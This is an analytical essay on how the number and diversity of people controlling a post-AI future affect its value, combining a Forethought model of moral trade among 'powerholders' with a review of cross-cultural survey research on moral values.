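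Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that the reasoning proves too much. If powerful beings with different values made the future worse for us, population growth would too, because every new person slightly reduces everyone else's share of the world's power. Yet few people would prefer to share the Earth with 800 million others instead of 8 billion for that reason. A larger population brings more inventions and trade, and probably higher incomes and longer lives. Someone else replies that Carlsmith is worried about a person who can rearrange whole galaxies, whereas in ordinary life people's concerns overlap and most people care about each other to some extent. The first commenter answers that even selfish people obey laws and trade with each other because they gain from it. That is a good reason not to fear one's neighbours, but it doesn't apply to a ruler whose machines do all the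 work, because he doesn't need to trade with anyone.

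## The case that the number of independent deciders matters most

Trade would matter again if many people each owned some of the galaxies, because someone who cared a great deal about the distant ones could buy them from people who hardly cared about them. Forethought builds a third view on this possibility in *The value of moral diversity*, which asks how many *powerholders* a near-best future needs. Powerholders are people with an independent say in how the future's resources are used. Even if people's ideals remain far apart after reflection, little may be lost as long as at least one powerholder has the right ideal and most of the others are easy to satisfy.

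In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves both sides thinking the world is a better place, or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling if Annie stops littering. Space could allow much bigger deals. People who want a common-sense utopia might take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to utilitarians, which would give each side nearly everything it wants.

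### A model of the deciders

The model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, has three types of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas*, named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping all beings, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of many kinds of flourishing beings. *Rivals* also have linear values, but they want to use the same resources for something incompatible with that goal, such as untouched empty space or endless copies of themselves. The rest are *easygoers*, who have diminishing values and might be happy with a pleasant Milky Way, whatever happens farther out.

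The resources of space then go to auction. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, but the distant galaxies stay cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all about equally rich, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of the attainable value. With three bodhisattvas and one rival, it would achieve 75%.

Anyone with linear values can do the same calculation for their own ideal by counting people who share it as bodhisattvas and people with incompatible linear values as rivals.

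Let *p* be the share of bodhisattvas in the population and *q* the share of rivals, and pick *N* powerholders at random. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*, and in that case nobody does anything worthwhile with the distant galaxies. Otherwise at least one person bids for them. Any given bidder is a bodhisattva with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), so on average bodhisattvas make up that share of the bidders, however many there are. The expected value is therefore

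*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value is 0.01% with one decider, about 1% with 100, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with a million. It can't rise above 50%, because rivals get half of the distant galaxies on average.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. A single decider gives everything or nothing, and nothing is far more likely. With 10,000 powerholders, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a bodhisattva. There is a 23% chance of bodhisattvas without any rivals, which gives the full value, and a 40% chance that the two types have to share. With a million powerholders, there would be about a hundred of each type, and the result would almost certainly be close to 50% of the full value.

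Having more powerholders improves the expected outcome only because they can trade. If each used his own share of the resources without trading, bodhisattvas would control *B*/*N* of the total, which averages *p* for any *N*. One random ruler would then be as good, on average, as a million random powerholders. With trade, easygoers give up the distant galaxies for little in return, so a single bodhisattva among 10,000 people can end up with most of the universe.

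### How common are bodhisattvas and rivals?

To estimate *p*, Forethought multiplies three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people would be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good as they see it. Between 10% and 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and between 1% and 100% of those would have started from the right moral intuitions. The product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 4.

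The choice within this range matters enormously, as does the number of rivals:

| Deciders | *p* = *q* = 1 in 4 | *p* = *q* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = *q* = 1 in a million | *p* = 1 in 10,000, *q* = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 43% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 43% | 1% |

If a quarter of people are bodhisattvas, Habryka and Herd are right that a random ruler has a reasonable chance of doing well, and ten powerholders would achieve almost as much as a million could. If only one person in a million is a bodhisattva, even 10,000 powerholders will probably not include one.

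One way to handle this uncertainty is to treat every order of magnitude in the range as equally likely and keep *q* equal to *p*. The expected value is then about 2% for one decider, 18% for a hundred, 37% for 10,000 and 50% for a million. Each tenfold increase in deciders adds roughly nine percentage points, which is the pattern Forethought reports up to about a million. Nearly all of the 2% for a single decider comes from the possibility that bodhisattvas are common.

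Forethought expects rivals to be about as rare as bodhisattvas, since both care about distant galaxies, which is unusual. But *Convergence and Compromise*, its earlier essay, makes a much less hopeful guess. It suggests that if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists might make up about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear values. That implies that about a tenth of all people have such values. If so, and if *p* is 1 in 10,000, the expected value in the model can never exceed 0.1%. With ten deciders, it reaches about two thirds of that limit. Spreading power widely would then multiply the expected value by ten, compared with 5,000 when rivals are as rare as bodhisattvas.

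Rivals may also become more common over time. Most people today care little about distant galaxies, but somebody who has everything he wants nearby may start to want more distant things. He might also change his mind after reflection, or find new ways to benefit personally from vast resources. The timing of a bargain could therefore matter, because an easygoer might give up his claim to the distant galaxies for little in return while he is relatively poor, but demand a much larger share once he is rich.

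### Goods that everyone values a little

If rivals are common, they might still cooperate on something they all care about slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of copies of himself at one unit, a galaxy used for a shared good, such as civilisations of happy people, at a thousandth of a unit, and a galaxy of copies of anyone else at nothing. If everyone fills his own galaxy with copies of himself, each gets one unit of value. If they all use their galaxies for the shared good, each gets 1,000 units, because he values what happens in all million galaxies.

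Suppose a person values the shared good at *m* times his private one. When *N* people agree to switch, each gives up one unit and gets *N* × *m*, so the deal is worthwhile only if *N* is at least 1/*m*. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one in a million and 1, so adding powerholders would keep making such deals easier until there were about a million of them. It doubts that *m* is often much below one in a million, partly because such a weak preference would be hard to tell from none at all.

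By comparison, a compromise like the one between people who value bliss and people who value wisdom can at most double what each side gets. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred participants and a society close to ideal for all of them.

Forethought also works through a case with $100 trillion to spend. A single decider spends $400 on his own ordinary needs, the rest on copies of himself, and nothing on the shared good. Ten billion people with the same tastes also spend nothing on the shared good if they can't coordinate, but they spend $99 trillion on it if they can. The single decider cares about the shared good, but he always gets more satisfaction from spending the next dollar on himself. So the slight concern for others that Herd relies on wouldn't be enough in a ruler with linear selfish values.

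However, people have to keep to the deal. Each person would prefer everybody else to fund the shared good while he keeps making copies of himself. Governments deal with this today by taxing people. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work as well, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. A person might even alter his mind so that he no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute. A million owners without a common government might therefore fund no more of it than a dictator would.

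The result also depends on how people trade one good off against another. Many people today behave as though they set aside a fixed share of their money for each kind of good, whatever its price. A ruler who did that would fund the shared good even on his own, and dividing his power among a million similar people wouldn't increase the share spent on it.

A ruler with linear selfish values might have another reason to fund the shared good. If the universe is large enough to contain many beings who reason as he does, he could treat his own choice as evidence of theirs. Choosing the shared good would suggest that many of them had chosen it too, and he would value what they produced, but not the copies of themselves they would otherwise have made. This reason applies only to a ruler who accepts an unusual theory of rational choice and cares what happens in places he can never affect.

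### Better reflection, and more ways to go wrong

The powerholders may also change each other's minds. A sole ruler could end up among flatterers who depend on him, while someone who shares power has peers who can tell him he is wrong. Forethought thinks ten to a hundred powerholders would provide most of this benefit. Several groups might also provide it, each made up of like-minded people, for instance if company staff and government officials carried out a coup together. The powerholders lose this benefit if they avoid one another and talk only to friends and flattering AI systems. Herd's honest AI adviser might give a sole ruler the same criticism, if he wanted to hear it.

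A larger group is also more likely to include someone with a rare but important moral insight. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post, describes a similar argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They think society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions because, although most of these will be mistaken, a few may be real advances, as early opposition to slavery was. People can campaign against slavery without holding power, but Forethought replies that in future, people without power might lack the AI labour to develop their ideas, or might not dare to annoy the powerholders they depend on.

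Still, one thoughtful powerholder could do this work for everyone by having AI systems make the best case for every known moral view and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, and therefore sees little further benefit in having more than 10,000 powerholders.

More powerholders also bring more danger. Forethought adds *destroyers* to the model, any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might deliberately set off a physical process that wipes out the universe, or carry out a threat to do so. If a share *d* of people are destroyers, the chance of having none among *N* powerholders is (1 − *d*)^*N*. For small *d*, the new expected value is the earlier formula multiplied by this chance, and it rises and then falls as *N* grows. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 people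 are destroyers. With bodhisattvas and rivals at 1 in 10,000 each, the best number of powerholders is about 50,000 at the low end of that range and about 5,500 at the high end.

Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do so much damage, because other powerholders could demand safeguards before letting anybody leave the solar system. Ordinary threats may be a more serious problem. Forethought points out that if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources. Decent people may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of their wealth to extortion. On moral views that give bad things extra weight, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good in the future. One advantage of a one-actor future is that a sole ruler has nobody to threaten.

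Combining these effects, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million. It suspects the true figure is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. Based on the models alone, a million randomly chosen people would do about as well as all eight billion, while a random group of ten would usually do very badly. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important, even compared with preventing a growing concentration of wealth.

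### Deciders who resemble each other

The calculation assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from the living population, but people who seize power together are usually much more alike. Suppose 1,000 employees of an AI company take over. If they were a random sample of a population in which bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value would be about 9%. If they all end up with the same reflective values, they count as one decider, and the expected value is 0.01%. If they split into ten equal factions, each with its own shared reflective values, it is about 0.1%.

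Members of a group can differ on many things and still have this problem. Suppose that 1 in 100 members of one group is a bodhisattva, and that ninety-nine other groups of the same size have none. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000. But 1,000 people from one randomly chosen group have only about a 1% chance of including a bodhisattva, compared with about 10% for 1,000 people picked from the whole population.

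The group may also have unusual values on average. Suppose bodhisattvas are the 1 in 10,000 people whose concern for others exceeds some threshold. If the average concern for others is half a standard deviation lower among people who seize power, with the same spread, only about 1 in 80,000 of them would pass that threshold, even though the two distributions overlap by 80%.

Similarity among deciders can also break up deals to fund shared goods. Forethought imagines ten people from ten nations who each value spending on national glory 80% as much as spending on copies of themselves, and spending on bliss 11% as much. Together they would fund bliss, because each would get 110% of the value they could get alone. Forethought says that with two people from each nation, everybody would switch to national glory. That seems to be a mistake, because each person would get 160% if pairs funded glory,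 but 220% if all twenty funded bliss. But a large bloc could break the deal. If 11 of the 20 came from one nation, each of them would get 880% by funding its glory together and would have little reason to join the others.

### People who are easy to satisfy

The main calculation measures the future by an ideal with linear values. Forethought thinks diminishing values would probably strengthen the case for more powerholders, but such values could also make a much smaller number sufficient. Take an easygoer who has no power himself and would be content if somebody set aside one galaxy for people like him. If a tenth of the population would do that, he has a 10% chance with one random ruler, 65% with ten powerholders, and more than 99% with fifty. If nine tenths would do it, as Herd's argument suggests, he has a 90% chance with a single ruler. When there are several powerholders, the others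 must let the donor set the galaxy aside.

Economic games in many cultures could help estimate how common such generosity is. Surveys can ask what sort of future people want and whether they would let others live differently, and can compare the answers of the groups most likely to gain power with everybody else's. Whether people would let others live differently matters because an easygoer who would give up resources to keep artificial minds out of the distant galaxies would bid against the bodhisattvas, and so would count as a rival in the model.

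Surveys can't measure the rarest ideals. The joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study covers 156,000 people. If 1 person in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, it would contain about 16 of them, but if 1 respondent in 1,000 ticked the wrong box, about 156 false cases would hide them. If the rate were one in a million, the file would probably contain none, and a count of zero would show only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 50,000. A survey could also detect these people only if they already knew what they would want after long reflection. No survey of values can establish whether powerholders will be able to enforce their deals, or whether whoever reaches the distant galaxies first will keep those galaxies.

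## How much moral values differ between societies

Surveys show that, on the broadest questions, ordinary people in different societies mostly care about the same things, though surveys can't count rare idealists.

### What most societies agree on

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 nations rated Schwartz's ten types of value. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54. The average ranking was almost the same in all three groups of samples. Benevolence, or caring for the people one is close to, came first, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power came last.

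They then correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations in its set, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average correlation was 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The main exception was Africa, where the averages were 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. They also agreed closely with each other, which suggests that their ranking really is different. In a few samples, however, including those from Nigeria and Uganda, the answers were too muddled to tell several of the value types apart.

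Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common ranking reflects what societies need. Families and groups fall apart if their members don't help each other. They also need people to work and solve problems, and people stop contributing if they never get anything for themselves. Parents and teachers therefore praise helpfulness more than the pursuit of power. If this is right, it is only somewhat reassuring about a sole ruler, who would probably have learned the usual values as a child but would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

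The correlations also compare averages, which can agree far more closely than individuals do. Suppose each person's ratings combine a common ranking with personal quirks, and correlate 0.5 with the common ranking. Two people drawn at random would then correlate only 0.25, but the averages of two groups of 200 people would correlate more than 0.98, because the quirks mostly cancel out. A single ruler's values would include such quirks, so correlations between averages can overstate how closely those values would match other people's.

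Anthropologists' descriptions of whole societies also point to a common core. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for judgments of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

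Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using software to count words associated with each of the seven moral values. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor variations by region and by how societies get food.

These studies make it unlikely that any large society has a morality the others wouldn't recognise. They don't show what people do when two of the seven behaviours conflict, or whom people think they should help. Helping one's group and being brave are also virtues in a soldier, so two nations at war could approve of all seven behaviours equally strongly while each wanted a future without the other.

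### Moral foundations outside the West

The moral foundations questionnaire shows larger differences, but critics doubt that it measures the same thing everywhere. Iurino and Saucier tested a short form of the original questionnaire in 27 countries in 2020 and concluded that its scores couldn't be used to compare them. National averages are comparable only if people who care equally about something give the same answer wherever they live. Outside the West, answers within the care and fairness sets of questions were also especially weakly correlated, so it was unclear whether each set measured one concern or several.

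*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, a study of 30 WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD societies, came to a more favourable conclusion. The two studies disagree about whether people's answers fall into the same five groups everywhere. Even if they do, countries' averages might not be comparable, because people in one country might choose lower numbers than people elsewhere to express the same degree of concern.

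In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues accepted much of the criticism and wrote a new questionnaire. It has 36 statements, such as "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue", which people rate from 1 to 5 by how well each describes them. In the main test, 3,902 people in 19 nations answered it online, about 205 in each. The team chose the samples to reflect each nation's mix of ages, genders and political views.

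Average care scores ranged from 3.62 in Peru to 4.38 in Egypt, except in Japan, where the average was 3.03. Purity scores varied far more, from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. If the answers roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Irish respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen Egyptian 35% of the time on care, but only 7% of the time on purity. Several purity statements concern sex, including one about admiring people who remain virgins until marriage. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45.

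The new questionnaire addresses part of the criticism. The team checked how many statements worked differently in some countries and treated up to 25% as acceptable. Care, equality, proportionality and authority passed. Loyalty barely passed, at 24.6%, and purity failed, at 39.5%. Purity is also the foundation on which nations differ most, so the comparisons are least reliable where the differences are largest. Better questions probably wouldn't eliminate a gap as wide as the one between Ireland and Egypt, but its exact size is unreliable.

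*Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, a commentary by moral foundations researchers, concludes that WEIRD nations endorse purity and loyalty least, but the data include exceptions. Japan scored lower on loyalty than any Western nation in the sample. Chile and Argentina scored about as low on purity as Ireland and New Zealand, though the purity statements worked especially badly in those two Latin American countries.

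Atari and colleagues also looked at which moral concerns go together. In the United States, care and equality form one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity form another, a division Americans know as the difference between liberals and conservatives. Of the 19 nations, only Ireland and New Zealand showed a similar division. Peru had a different one, and in the other sixteen all six foundations formed a single cluster. In most of these countries, it would therefore be a bad guess that a very compassionate future ruler would be relaxed about obedience and tradition, though an American might expect it.

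### Choices between values

Dilemmas make people choose between concerns that questionnaires usually ask about one at a time. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) set up a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill if it couldn't avoid killing somebody. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

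The team grouped 130 countries by the pattern of their answers and found three clusters: a Western one with North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one with countries such as Japan and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one with much of Latin America. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The sample is huge but unrepresentative, because people chose to visit the site and many were young, educated men.

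Judgments about trolley cases also follow a common pattern across societies but differ in degree. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, asked about three ways of killing one person to save five. On average, 81% of people approved of diverting the trolley onto a track where it would hit one man, 72% approved of diverting it when the man's body was needed to stop it, and 51% approved of pushing him off a footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied considerably. People were less willing to sacrifice the man in societies where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones, perhaps because people who seem ruthless there risk losing friends they can't easily replace.

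Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated some classic trolley experiments in 45 countries. People in every cluster of countries objected more to killing one person to save others when the killer had to use physical force. In Western countries, this objection was stronger when the killer also intended the harm as a means to his goal, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive.

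Even when countries differ widely on such questions, most of the disagreement is within countries. If 35% of people in one country and 65% in another equally large country approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, the difference between the countries would account for only 9% of the variation in answers.

Small-scale societies differ in how much intentions matter when judging an act, although many Westerners consider their importance obvious. For example, everyone disapproves of theft, but people disagree about whether mistaking the item for your own is a good excuse. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, Barrett and colleagues (2016) told 322 people in ten societies stories about somebody who did harm or broke a taboo, either on purpose or by accident. Eight of the societies lived by hunting and gathering, herding or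 small-scale farming, and the other two were in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. Intentions mattered to some extent in all ten, but they made a large difference in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. With only about 32 people per society, the exact order of the ten is uncertain, but the range is wide.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Nine questions made people choose between protecting individuals and protecting groups or traditions, such as between causing someone pain and being disloyal to their kin. The survey also asked how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours, such as cursing, kissing and eating, were in ten situations, such as a funeral or a job interview. Societies that put individuals first were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but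 stricter about behaviour that might bother others in a particular setting. Such a society might, for example, be more accepting of swearing but less accepting of shouting on a bus. The participants were 27 on average and more than half were students, so older and less educated people might answer differently.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Fischer and Schwartz found that people nearly everywhere place high importance on values linked to autonomy, close relationships and competence. They thought conformity was the only kind of value on which a country's culture might amount to a shared outlook. They also ruled out two ways their method could have produced this agreement by hiding real differences. People may judge themselves against their neighbours, so that a strict person in a strict country calls himself average, and people in different countries may use rating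 scales differently.

The averages and spreads that Atari and colleagues published allow a rough calculation of how much of the variance in each moral foundation is between countries. The second column leaves out Japan because Japan has a large effect on the results.

| Foundation | Between-country share, 19 nations | Without Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 14% | 7% |
| Equality | 10% | 7% |
| Proportionality | 14% | 9% |
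| Loyalty | 18% | 12% |
| Authority | 17% | 8% |
| Purity | 30% | 29% |

Japan had the lowest average on every foundation except purity. The Japanese may care less about both suffering and authority than people in the other countries, or they may just be more reluctant to say that a statement describes them extremely well. The team's checks can't distinguish between these explanations, because a habit that lowers all the answers equally looks the same as weaker concern. Japan alone accounts for about half of the between-country share for care and authority, but almost none of it for purity.

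These figures are fairly typical. Among about 145,000 workers, language group accounted for 7 to 17% of the variation in personal values and 3 to 12% of the variation in personality traits. Culture seems to shape values only somewhat more than it shapes traits such as being outgoing, which few people would say culture determines.

If 14% of the variation in values is between countries, two people from different countries typically differ about 8% more than two people from the same country. If the share is 30%, they differ about 20% more. These are averages over all pairs of countries, but some pairs are much further apart than others.

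Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, developed a measure of the cultural distance between two populations. They adapted it from a statistic biologists use to measure how far two populations have diverged genetically. Applied to answers from the World Values Survey, it measures how much of the variation in answers lies between the two populations rather than within them. The distance is 0 if their answers have the same distribution, and 1 if everyone within each population agrees but the two populations disagree completely.

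The distance from the United States is 0.053 for New Zealand, 0.085 for Russia, 0.115 for Japan, 0.130 for Nigeria, 0.149 for Morocco and 0.234 for Egypt. If we read each number as the share of variation that lies between the two countries, and assume that opinion is equally spread in both, an American and a New Zealander typically differ about 5% more than two people from the same country do, and an American and an Egyptian about 27% more. A worldwide average would hide the fact that a decider from one foreign country may be five times as "foreign" as a decider from another. However, the measure treats all questions alike, so it doesn't separate harmless differences from ones that would ruin a future for somebody.

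Asking more questions wouldn't widen the gap between people from different countries relative to the gap between people from the same country, because both gaps would grow at the same rate.

Suppose an Egyptian has to live in a future that one unknown person decides. On most of what these studies measure, he would learn more about that person's values from their own answers than from their nationality. People who support their own country's AI programme mainly to keep foreign values from winning would therefore gain little on most scales if their country won, because the decider's values would be only slightly closer to their own. They would gain more if they care mainly about purity or conformity.

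A ruler's nationality could still matter a great deal, because people everywhere approve of helping their own group. He might favour his compatriots even if he has the same values as everybody else. An Egyptian and an American who are equally loyal to their countries would get the same loyalty score but hand out the galaxies very differently.

The figures are also relevant to Forethought's case for having many powerholders. A random sample of people from one country would contain most of the world's variety on five of the six moral foundations, and about 70% on the sixth, purity. Choosing powerholders from many countries would therefore add less variety than choosing them independently of each other. This may not hold for very rare ideals, which could be concentrated in a few communities.

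### The same goods with different weights

People can agree about what is good and still weigh the goods differently. This weakens the argument, which Habryka and Herd could make from the shared ranking, that almost anyone would build a future most people like. Schwartz and Bardi found a correlation of 0.93 between the average ratings of teachers and students, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, and students more about achievement and pleasure. Such differences cause little trouble in ordinary life because nobody has the power to reorganise everything around their own priorities.

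Suppose a ruler and one other person value only freedom and harmony. The ruler gives freedom 60% of the weight and harmony 40%, and the other person does the opposite. One unit of resources buys the same amount of either good. If both people measure value by adding up the weighted amounts, the ruler does best by spending everything on freedom and nothing on harmony, even though she values both. The other person then gets 0.4 units of value per unit of resources instead of a possible 0.6, which is two thirds of his best outcome.

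The result changes if both want the goods in combination. Suppose each person's value is the product of the two amounts, with each amount raised to the power of its weight. A future without harmony is now worthless to her too, so she divides the resources 60 to 40. He would have preferred 40 to 60, but he gets about 92% of the value of his best outcome.

Whether people want a mixture of the goods matters a lot when their weights are fairly similar, but wanting a mixture hardly helps when their weights are very different. With weights of 90 to 10 for her and 10 to 90 for him, he gets 11% of his best outcome if they add up the goods and 17% if they want them in combination.

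The questionnaires measure neither of these things well. Somebody who rates benevolence 6 and tradition 3 hasn't said that benevolence deserves twice the resources, or that a world with no traditions would be acceptable if people were kind enough. The consensus Fischer and Schwartz found is therefore compatible with both MacAskill's fear that pursuing a slightly different ideal would lose most of the value and Habryka's expectation of a future that most people would enjoy. It is evidence against the idea that the decider's list of goods would be alien to everyone else.

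Exceptions to shared rules could cause just as much trouble. Nearly everyone thinks killing is wrong, but about half of the people in the trolley study would push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Most people never face such a choice, but a ruler who can move whole populations, redesign minds or decide which of two societies gets to exist might face similar choices every day. About half the people who agree with him that killing is wrong could think he was committing murder.

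## Religion, family and sexual morality

Nations differ more on purity than on any other moral foundation, and several of the purity statements concern sex. The same divide appears in answers to questions about specific sexual and family behaviour. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries whether nine behaviours were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table gives the percentage who answered "morally unacceptable" ("morally wrong" in the American version) in nine of the countries.

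| Country, 2025 | Homosexuality | Having an abortion | Getting a divorce | Married people having an affair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | 5 | 4 | 77 |
| Germany | 5 | 15 | 5 | 55 |
| Japan | 21 | 18 | 7 | 65 |
| United States | 39 | 47 | 23 | 90 |
| South Africa | 49 | 65 | 38 | 69 |
| India | 59 | 67 | 65 | 77 |
| Turkey | 80 | 51 | 17 | 92 |
| Indonesia | 93 | 93 | 45 | 92 |
| Nigeria | 96 | 86 | 55 | 83 |
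| Between-country share, all 25 countries | 33% | 26% | 16% | 6% |

In the last row, every country has equal weight, and each answer counts as either "unacceptable" or not. For the other five behaviours (gambling, drinking alcohol, and using marijuana, pornography or contraceptives), the share is between 12% and 20%. These figures depend on which countries are included, and this list has neither China nor any Arab country.

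Nationality can strongly predict a person's answer about homosexuality. A randomly chosen Swede and a randomly chosen Indonesian would disagree 89% of the time, compared with 10% for two Swedes and 13% for two Indonesians. But a Swede and an Indonesian would disagree about affairs only 27% of the time, less often than two Swedes would (35%).

The World Values Survey asks people to rate behaviours from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) compared answers from 55 countries in the survey's 2017 to 2022 round, covering 19 behaviours, including tax cheating and political violence. Countries differed most on sex before marriage and homosexuality. However, the paper counted missing answers as zeros, even where the survey had not asked the question, which may exaggerate some of the differences.

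Even fairly permissive countries disagree. Using data from the same round, King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023) reports that 79% of Swedes considered divorce justifiable, compared with 64% of Britons and 38% of Americans. For casual sex, the figure was 48% in Australia and 26% in France, and for euthanasia it was 55% in Germany and 47% in Britain. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Only 38% of Americans called divorce justifiable, but only 23% told Pew it was wrong, so many probably neither defend nor condemn it.

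### Disagreement among compatriots and fellow believers

Two thirds of the variation in views on homosexuality still lies within countries, mostly in those where opinion is divided. Two random Americans would disagree about it 48% of the time, while a random American and a random Swede would disagree only 40% of the time. So on this one question, an American would, on average, be slightly more likely to agree with a random Swedish decider than with a random American one.

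Some of these divisions follow religion, sex, age or education. Evans and colleagues found that 59% of American Protestants consider homosexuality wrong, compared with 34% of American Catholics. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women call it unacceptable. In Mexico, 70% of people without a secondary education disapprove of using marijuana, compared with 39% of those with one. Older people are usually stricter, but not about affairs. In Canada, 85% of people under 40 condemn them, compared with 73% of those over 40.

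A person's religion doesn't reliably predict their views on questions such as abortion unless you also know where they live. In Indonesia, 93% of Muslims consider abortion unacceptable, but only a third of Muslims in Israel do. Among Christians, the figure is 40% in Spain and 7% in Sweden. Most people with no religion in Brazil and South Africa also think abortion is wrong. If a Christian or a Muslim took sole control of the future, we could predict little about the family law they would choose from their religion alone.

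### Wishes about how other people live

If people cared only about their own lives, plentiful resources would settle most of these disputes. One galaxy could have Nigerian norms and another Swedish ones, and everyone could move to whichever they preferred.

But many people also have *external preferences*, or preferences about how other people live. Someone who wants women to stay out of politics, or wants all children to learn obedience, won't be satisfied just because his own household lives that way. Extra resources can make things worse for him, because they allow more people to live in ways he objects to.

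For example, suppose a believer gets half the maximum value he could get from any future if just one galaxy is full of people who live as he thinks right, and loses a millionth of that maximum for each galaxy where people live in what he considers grave sin. If the rest of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are permissive, he loses 20,000 times the maximum, so he would consider the whole future far worse than extinction. If his objection instead levels off after the first few sinful galaxies, he may hardly mind the rest. The surveys described here don't measure which of these is closer to what people feel.

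People with liberal views have preferences about how others live, too. Many would be horrified by a galaxy in which gay teenagers grew up among people who punished them for being gay. A right to leave would help adults, but children don't choose the society they are born into, and their parents might regard outside interference as a greater wrong than the punishment.

People don't always want to ban what they disapprove of. Nine in ten Americans condemn affairs, but presumably far fewer would want the police to investigate them. Sometimes the law matches popular disapproval. Same-sex couples can't marry in Indonesia or Nigeria, according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Americans Think Their Fellow Citizens Are ‘Morally Bad’*. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a future majority could ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. A sole ruler could impose such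 bans everywhere at once, even if most people disagreed.

A permissive ruler would cause the opposite problem. Herd accepts that some people with strong religious commitments would recoil from the free and happy future he expects. Their number depends on how many people who disapprove of, say, homosexuality would still object to it in galaxies they never see. If only a few would, his account holds up fairly well against this evidence, but if most would, a free and happy future could score below zero by the ideals of a large part of humanity.

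### Values people refuse to sell

A ruler might try to compensate people for living alongside things they find intolerable. Compensation may fail if the matter involves a *sacred value*, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. Philip Tetlock and other psychologists have studied such refusals in the laboratory. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Scott Atran and Robert Axelrod, notes that this research has often relied on American college students, who had little at stake.

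Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed compromise on the issues at stake. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however large, could justify compromise. These "moral absolutists", as the researchers classed them, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four fifths of the refugees.

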